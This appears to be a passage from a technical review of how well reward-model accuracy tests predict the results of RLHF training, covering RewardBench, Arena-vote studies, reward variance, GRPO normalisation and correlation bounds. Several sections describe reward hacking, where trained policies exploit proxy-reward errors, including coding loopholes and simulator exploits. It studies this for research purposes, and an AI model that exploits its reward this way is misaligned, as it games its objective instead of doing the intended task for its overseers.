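Switching to another test would not have shown that the reward model and the policy would work badly together, because none of the tests Malik and colleagues used takes the policy into account. They scored the same 17 reward models on the original RewardBench and three other tests, and the scores correlated with those on RewardBench 2 at between 0.89 and 0.97. The Llama-based reward models scored high on all of these tests.

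### Training judged by human votes

The tests in Malik and colleagues' study mostly have right answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead judged trained models by which ones people preferred. They used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The base policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest became the "chosen" response, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the "rejected" response.

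The researchers then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward model scores responses only before training starts, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes than it would under PPO. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-n sampling, since the reward model picks each chosen response from 16 that the base policy wrote.

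Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared anonymous responses from the nine trained policies and three unaltered Llama models, casting 12,190 votes. The best policy had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without the extra training scored 1178, with a 95% interval from 1168 to 1187. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below that, so almost half of these well-regarded reward models brought no measurable benefit.

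Larger reward models did not always train better policies either. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models, had the lowest score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

Frick and colleagues built a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations to find out what could have predicted these results. One part has 16,038 earlier human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. Ranking accuracy on the human votes predicted the results best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable problems was less predictive overall, and mathematics was the most informative of the five subjects in that part.

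The researchers had each reward model rank 20 language models by how often it preferred their responses, and compared this ranking with the one from human votes, using the Spearman and Kendall coefficients. Neither coefficient had any appreciable relationship with how well the trained policies did. Like BLEU in translation, a reward model can rank whole systems well while often misjudging individual responses, and the policy learns from individual responses. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports results for difficult prompts, where Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any other reward model, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.95. But it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest of any reward model, and the policy it trained scored 1173.

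The original RewardBench did worst, with scores that correlated negatively with the Arena scores across these nine reward models. The selection of models may partly explain this, because all nine did well on RewardBench and their scores differed little. Developers may also have tuned their models to the first version of the test. Malik and colleagues suggest this because scores on the old and new versions agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

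The 0.77 figure also calls for caution. It rests on nine data points, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. It was also the highest of many correlations, across seven measures and seven categories of prompt as well as the results on checkable problems, so it is probably partly due to luck. The test and the final evaluation also both depend on the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations with the human-vote test weakened slightly, while those with the checkable problems stayed the same.

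### Making a test more predictive

Some of these experiments also show how a test's design affects its usefulness. Wen and colleagues first varied the prompts. In best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in other categories. A developer who plans to use best-of-n sampling for mathematics should therefore test the reward model on mathematics. Under PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results in mathematics, lower than the correlation for accuracy on safety prompts. They suspect that different kinds of prompts influence one another when a single policy trains on them all.

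In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts without changing their meaning. This did little harm to the test's predictions for best-of-n sampling, but the test's correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose.

It made no consistent difference whether the policy itself or another model had written the test responses, and the quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative comparisons were between a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and between a very good response and a middling one for PPO. PPO changes the policy more, so during training the reward model increasingly has to distinguish between responses that are already good.

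Adding responses to each prompt helped a little. With two responses per prompt, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about 0.64 with the results of both best-of-n sampling and PPO. With five, the correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. But labelling costs depend on the number of comparisons, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the number of comparisons was fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results but had no significant benefit for PPO.

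Frick and colleagues compared ways to combine scores from different categories of prompts and found that the lowest category score was more predictive than the average. Using low scores this way raised the best correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. That is a tiny change for nine data points, but the same pattern appeared for nearly every measure they tried. Their explanation is that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any category, however good the reward model is elsewhere. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robotics case in which a visual reward model's overall score hid its poor performance on a subset of cases, and training amplified those cases. The robot succeeded at its task more often, but one type of failure became more common.

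### Can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. The experiments trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether the answers were relevant, factual and complete.

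The researchers varied the accuracy of their reward models by training them for between two and 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these reward models to train policies with PPO, and checked the policies at regular intervals. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

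The main weakness is that the gold graders were no more reliable than the reward models they were used to check. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were almost exactly those of the best proxies. A policy could have come first because the gold grader scored its answers too highly, and nobody read the answers to rule this out.

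The researchers also used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would change if they repeated the training. They searched for the best policy across many combinations of reward model and training length. If the results are noisy and most of the candidates are in the middle of the range, the best one can easily come from there by chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give feedback better suited to the task. Their measurements do not point to a single mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher but less varied rewards for factuality, and lower but more varied rewards for completeness. The study does support the conclusion that a reward model's most accurate checkpoint isn't always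 the best one for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts from such findings and develops a theory in which the spread of the rewards matters as well as their accuracy.

The more recent *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are generally good, but only one meets the user's criteria. The researchers used six reward models to guide Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, and had a larger Qwen model grade the results against those criteria. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' test accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

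The least accurate of the six reward models, the 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, came second with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Its PPO policy scored 0.329, just behind the leader's 0.333 and about twice the third-place score. This model accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings. Without it, the Spearman correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO.

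A result that depends so heavily on one reward model can't establish much. With six reward models and a correlation of 0.37, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.91. The study calls its rankings statistically robust because it measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area. Using that many pairs makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

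### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once best-of-n sampling and training are considered separately. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model chooses among responses that the base policy wrote, which resemble the responses in a typical test. Wen and colleagues give the usual formula for the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the base policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and only about 6.2 for 1,280. PPO repeatedly updates the policy in response to the scores, so the policy may end up writing text that the base policy would almost never have produced. A test taken before training contains few examples of such text.

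How much the reward models differ in quality matters just as much. Wen and colleagues got a wide range by choosing how many labels to flip. When they varied the amount of training data instead, the reward models were more alike and the correlation with best-of-n results fell considerably. Frick and colleagues compared only strong candidates, which makes any test look less predictive. Malik and colleagues' PPO results include both a wide and a narrow range. The correlation was 0.88 for the 12 matched reward models and negligible for the nine good ones.

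Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues did this for each PPO run, after trying several settings. Suppose one policy climbs to 60 and stays there, while another climbs to 60 and then falls to 45. Both would score 60, although the second policy's reward model is much riskier to use without a reliable gold grader to show when to stop training. Part of the plateau may come from this practice. Chen and colleagues also selected the best policies from evaluations during training, and they stopped training if the KL divergence passed 20. *Personalized RewardBench* used no KL penalty, and some of its policies collapsed. One scored 0.007 on questions about art and entertainment, where the untrained policy had scored 0.123. In that study, a reward model's rank under PPO depended partly on whether training had collapsed.

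Finally, the studies define a better model differently, so a reward model can be a poor choice by one standard and a good one by another. Wen and colleagues judge a model by the score it gets from a sibling of the proxy, Malik and colleagues mostly by whether its answers are correct, and Frick and colleagues by human votes, which style may sway. On the difficult prompts in LMArena's results, a simple baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8% of human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did. One of those three, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, still trained the fourth-best policy by human votes and was the second most accurate of the nine on the problems with checkable answers.

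For best-of-n sampling, choosing a reward model by its score on a test that resembles the intended use is reasonable. For training, a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is not enough to select it. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's data and training settings to a model from the policy's own lineage. A developer with several good candidates would still need to run short training trials and use a gold grader that played no part in the training to compare the resulting policies.

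## Why does accuracy alone not predict the result of training?

Policy gradient training depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are and how often the policy writes each response, and ranking accuracy measures neither. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be extremely slow even with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Shang and colleagues prove that some wrong scores do no harm and a few speed up learning.

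### The same ranking with different spreads

Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C to a prompt equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both have perfect accuracy, but they differ in reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses the policy writes. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses:

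$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

The variance is about 0.67 for the widely spread scores and 0.000067 for the narrow ones.

A language model computes numbers called logits and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. In the simplest case, each complete response has its own logit, and one step of policy gradient changes that logit by the product of the step size, the response's probability and its advantage. With a step size of 1, the wide scores raise A's logit by 0.33 and lower C's by the same amount, so A's probability goes from 33.3% to 44.8%. The narrow scores change the logits by only 0.0033, and A's probability reaches 33.4%. With the narrow scores, the average reward barely changes with the policy's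 parameters, so if the steps are small, training needs 100 times as many to produce the same policy.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models that build a response piece by piece. The time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \geq C \cdot \left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on the desired gain, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy reward. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new step was to show that the gradient also can't grow quickly once training starts. The bound is loose: cutting the variance by a factor of 10,000, as in the example, raises it only about 22 times.

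A reward model's accuracy places almost no limit on how quickly or slowly training raises the true reward. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly yet raises it quickly. The inaccurate one works because it scores a single good response far above all the others. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate logit for every response. The result doesn't imply that accuracy is bad, since some reward models train quickly and others slowly at almost any level of accuracy. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

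### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent response and −1 to all others. If a policy produces the excellent response 20% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64. If a second policy produces it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0004 and training makes little progress. The second policy would learn faster from a reward model that rewarded a different good response, one the policy already produces fairly often. Razin and colleagues prove that the reward model that trains one policy faster can train another more slowly, even if the two policies start out equally good.

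Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM, a strong reward model, was the gold grader. The researchers trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the comparisons were between the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the training prompts, which kept the ranking on each prompt but removed most of the spread. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale. Four of them, including ArmoRM itself, show the range:

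| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened ArmoRM raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. Early in training, one proxy even raised the gold score faster than the original ArmoRM did. With longer training, however, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

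After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward across the six proxies, and 0.83 with the rise in gold score (approximate 95% interval 0.07 to 0.98). In repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation with the gold score was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance therefore predicts how fast the proxy reward rises much better than how fast quality improves. The improvement in quality also depends on the covariance between the proxy and the true reward.

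The researchers also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the gold score most for their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, by 0.320 compared with 0.280 for the runner-up. It raised the score least for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by 0.097 compared with 0.124 for the best model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and never produced the largest rise in gold score.

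### Does rescaling the rewards help?

Multiplying every score by a constant increases the variance, but it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few sampled responses. Razin and colleagues tried this scaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends.

GRPO normalizes more strongly because it divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. In the three-response example, both sets of scores then give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the difference in speed disappears. GRPO would also treat the flattened ArmoRM almost exactly like the original, since the two differ only by a constant factor on each prompt. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the four public reward models. The best one still varied between policies, although the differences among the four were within the noise on the fine-tuned Llama model. These experiments used two responses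 per prompt, and with only two, GRPO's advantages depend on which response scored higher, not by how much.

Ignoring the size of the gap between scores harms training if that size is informative. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes eight responses, seven with equal scores and one with a higher score. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the gap is 1 or 0.001. If the 0.001 gap is random error, GRPO reinforces that error as strongly as it would a gap of 1.

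Suppose a reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Errors then make up 90% of the variance in scores on the second prompt, where the responses are nearly equal in quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which gives both prompts equal weight. Without this division, the second prompt would have little influence, because its total variance is 0.10, compared with 1.09 for the first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

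Experiments with learned reward models support this concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) links the division to reward hacking in image generation. Common image reward models give nearly identical scores to images for the same prompt, so training magnifies trivial differences, and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

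In other cases, rescaling cannot help. If every response in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero (*Save Your Saturated Data*, 2026). A response that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about 0.08% of groups of eight, so GRPO can rarely reinforce it.

Developers still disagree about the division. The argument for it, given in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), is that evening out the size of the advantages makes training more stable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, and DAPO, which changes the set of groups that contribute to the update. Other methods leave the formula unchanged. *MMR1* (2025) selects training prompts with high reward variance, while *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to right-or-wrong rewards and reports faster training. The noise breaks ties but contains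 no information about which response is better.

### Which errors matter?

Shang and colleagues start from the same rule for how logits change. If each response has its own logit $z(y)$, then

$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\left(r_P(y) - \bar{r}_P\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r_P(y)$ is its proxy reward and $\bar{r}_P$ is the policy's average proxy reward. The effect of a wrong score depends on both factors.

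An error in the proxy reward is usually benign if the wrong score is below the average proxy reward at the start of training. If that average is 0, scoring a terrible response −0.5 instead of −1 makes no practical difference, because the advantage is negative either way. It stays negative because the average never falls in this idealised kind of training. The exception is a low score for the best response, which stops the policy from learning it.

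Errors on responses the policy almost never writes are also benign, because each response's small probability multiplies its advantage. In the proof, the threshold below which a response's starting probability is negligible shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

An error in the proxy is harmful if it gives a bad response the highest score, which can lead to reward hacking. Less obviously, an error can also do harm when it scores a bad response above average but below the best one. If the policy writes that bad response often, its probability can grow first and delay progress towards the best response, even though the proxy still ranks the best response highest.

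By the same reasoning, an error can be beneficial. If a mediocre response is common, scoring it too low can stop training from raising its probability instead of the best response's.

### A mediocre response that slows training

Shang and colleagues illustrate this with five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. In one version, the policy starts by writing the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each of the others 15%. The average reward is then

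$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times (-1) = 0$$

Training on the true reward raises the best response's logit at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre response's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the best response initially loses probability even though its logit is rising.

The policy soon writes the mediocre response most of the time, and progress stalls. Suppose it writes the mediocre response 96% of the time and the best one 4%. The average reward is then 0.808, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.192, and its logit rises at a rate of about 0.008.

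Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average proxy reward starts at −0.9, so the best response has an advantage of 1.9 and every other response has −0.1. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, while the mediocre one's falls at 0.05. The policy moves towards the best response without first settling on the mediocre one. The true reward dips slightly at the start because the mediocre response, which is still fairly good, becomes less likely before the best one becomes likely enough to make up for it. The error would therefore not help in a very short run.

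Reward variance at the start of training would have predicted the opposite result, since it is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the wrong one. Training stalls because the variance later falls, to about 0.0015 when the policy is split 96% to 4%. A measurement taken before training can't detect this drop.

The theorem states that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. If that response starts with probability $p$, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the error takes time at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as $p$ shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million, though the real ratio may be larger.

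The proofs make strong simplifications, covering only a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. They also assume exact gradients, so even a very rare response contributes to every update, whereas in practice a response contributes only when the policy generates it. The five-response example gave similar results with sampled gradients, but it also had only one prompt. In a real language model, training on one prompt also affects responses to others.

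The result of training also depends on how similar the responses are. If the mediocre and best responses share features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding the mediocre response may then do no harm, and may even be necessary if the two are extremely similar. Such similarity could be common in practice, since a decent essay and an excellent one share many features.

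### Testing a harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how accuracy counts errors. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average proxy reward, $\bar{V}_P(x)$, which they estimate from ten responses to the prompt:

$$\text{HAcc}(r_P) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_k r_P(x, y_k^-) < \max\{r_P(x, y^+),\, \bar{V}_P(x)\}\right]$$

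Harm-aware accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy only in the term $\bar{V}_P(x)$. Because of this term, the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies.

To test the measure, the researchers used RLOO to train four language models with each of 13 reward models, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and the rise in gold score, with ArmoRM as the gold grader. In their published figures, switching to harm-aware accuracy raises the correlation from about 0.1 to 0.3 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from −0.1 to just under 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The correlation stays near −0.2 for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and near 0.3 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With only 13 reward models, even the highest of these correlations is compatible with no relationship.

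The new measure discounted almost no errors for the Qwen model, so it made no difference there. The model had no instruction training, and its responses probably scored so low that nearly every response in the test set scored above their average.

For both Llama policies, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also raised the gold score most. The same reward model had the highest harm-aware accuracy for OLMo, but it ranked eleventh out of 13 in raising the gold score. Giving less weight to improbable responses in the measure did not consistently improve the predictions. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

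Both measures can fail to predict the result of training, as they did for the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, close to the middle of the group, yet it produced the largest improvement of all 13 reward models for OLMo, 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the gold score by 1.945, while every other reward model raised it by at least 0.348. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama policy to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, which did not predict the collapse.

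### When partial credit slows learning

The theory also applies to automatic checks that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two extra instructions each. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

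If one instruction was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. If the policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

GRPO's rescaling strengthens the incentive to earn partial credit. If no response in a group follows both instructions, scores of 0.5 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, so a half-correct response is reinforced as strongly as a correct one would be. However, an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal in such a group. If the policy follows both instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 96 responses, the size used for Qwen, has about a 9% chance of including a success.

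The gap in starting difficulty also does not determine whether partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward will work better. In some other pairs of instructions, one was much easier than the other, but the policy still learned both quickly with partial credit, including in one case where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on tasks the policy almost never solved at first, where starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave better results than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

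## Does a correlation measured before training hold during training?

A correlation measured before training often does not hold during training. If the correlation is positive, a small enough step towards higher proxy reward will also raise the true reward. After that step, the policy produces a different mix of responses, and the correlation on those may be weaker or negative. How long the first measurement stays useful depends on how far the policy moves and which responses the proxy scores wrongly.

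### What a positive correlation proves

Suppose training multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by $e^{b\,r_P}$, where $r_P$ is the proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{b\,r_P(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{b\,r_P(x,y')}}$$

At $b = 0$ this is the base policy $\pi_0$, and a larger $b$ means stronger optimisation. The formula gives the policy that maximises average proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight $1/b$.

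Raising $b$ slightly changes each response's probability at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, the same rule that Ye and Benton used for a small training step. The true reward $r_T$ therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards:

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r_T] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_b}(r_P, r_T)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so the two have the same sign. But the covariance in the formula is taken under the current policy, which changes during training, so the correlation at $b = 0$ determines only the direction of the first step.

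The correlation between proxy and true reward can change sign quickly during training. In a small example, the base policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt. Half are poor, with a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Another 49% are good, and both rewards are 1. The last 1% are exploits, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

| $b$ | Poor | Good | Exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Correlation |
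|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 24.6% | 65.5% | 9.9% | 0.95 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 44.4% | 49.5% | 1.93 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.8% | 88.7% | 2.77 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

Training changes the mix of answers but not how the proxy scores each one. At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. But each unit increase in $b$ also multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to a good answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so exploits soon outnumber good answers. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.58 when $b$ is about 0.74. By $b = 1$ the correlation is negative, although the policy is still better than the base policy.

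Someone measuring the correlation before training could easily miss the exploits. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and the correlation in such a sample is exactly 1.

### Positive correlations in real training runs

Ye and Benton found a similar result with language models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the gold grader and Qwen3-8B as the starting point for the proxies. Even with a plain grading prompt, the proxy's scores correlated positively with the gold scores. Training on the proxy's scores raised the gold score at first, but overoptimisation began within a few hundred steps. The best checkpoint achieved only 8% of the improvement from training directly on the gold scores. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, the figure was 39%.

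The result depended heavily on what the proxy learned to predict. One proxy learned to predict only the gold grader's score. Every few hundred steps, the researchers retrained it on fresh stories from the current policy. Retraining sharply raised the correlation, but each time the policy overoptimised against the proxy within 200 steps. Another proxy learned from the same amount of data to reproduce the gold grader's written critique as well as its score. Training with that proxy recovered the entire improvement.

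A further experiment by Ye and Benton gives the clearest evidence that the starting correlation is not enough to predict how well a proxy will track the gold grader during training. They took critique-writing proxies from successive rounds of retraining and used each to train a new policy from scratch. Near the base policy, all the proxies agreed with the gold grader about equally well, so a measurement on the base policy's stories could not have told them apart. After several hundred steps, proxies from later rounds agreed with the gold grader more than earlier ones did. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the base policy's stories, did not.

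Measuring again during training helps, but it isn't fully reliable either. The researchers used each step's gradients to estimate how much the gold score would change, then added up the estimates. The total nearly always indicated improvement, even while the gold score was falling. They suggest this happens because quality can collapse much faster than it improves, since a policy can suddenly become incoherent or start writing far too much. First-order estimates like these are exact only for infinitely small steps, and real steps are larger. The study used only one or two random seeds per method, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact step counts. Among proxies built in similar ways, the one with the higher starting correlation usually trained a better policy.

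When a policy begins to exploit its reward also depends on factors other than the starting policy and the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems that contained loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. With the same starting policy, the onset changed when they varied the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem. It also differed between repeated runs with identical settings. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset than policies that hacked less often.

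Deng and colleagues found a way to predict the onset of reward hacking, but it needs data from training. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated eight unseen training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator's estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. The simulator has to be fitted to runs in the same environment, on problems from the same pool, and it works only for hacks that a detector can already recognise.

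### How far can the policy safely move?

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee from the starting correlation by adding a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base policy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the response.

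Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average of reward $R$ under policy $\pi$, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, and $\sigma$ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_0, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - J(\pi_0, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two policies are the same, but it grows much faster when the new policy favours things the base policy rarely did.

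To prove this, we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and it has variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to another can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The unexplained part can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the rise in the proxy, and the true reward must account for the rest.

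Best-of-n sampling makes the formula concrete, because its $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if no two scores are equal. Take a prompt on which the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution, and let $r = 0.9$. With 16 responses, $\chi^2$ is about 7.3 and the selected response scores 1.77 standard deviations above average:

$$\frac{1.77 - \sqrt{0.19 \times 7.3}}{0.9} \approx 0.66$$

The true reward must rise by at least 0.66 standard deviations. With 1,280 responses, the number that Wen and colleagues used, $\chi^2$ is about 639 and the selected response scores about 3.3 standard deviations above average:

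$$\frac{3.3 - \sqrt{0.19 \times 639}}{0.9} \approx -8.6$$

The bound now guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 8.6 standard deviations, which is useless. The true reward won't necessarily fall, but a correlation of 0.9 can't rule it out. The KL divergence rises only from about 1.8 to 6.2 between the two cases.

The bound can also be close to the actual change. In the three-answer example at $b = 1$, it guarantees a rise of at least 0.14 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 0.15. At $b = 2$, it allows a fall of up to 1.12 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 1.02.

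Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They tested this in five environments, only one of which involved a language model. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. The policy learned to block the on-ramps with self-driving cars, which kept motorway traffic fast while the cars waiting behind them never moved. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and in a diabetes simulator it favoured spending less on insulin. In a simple grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy.

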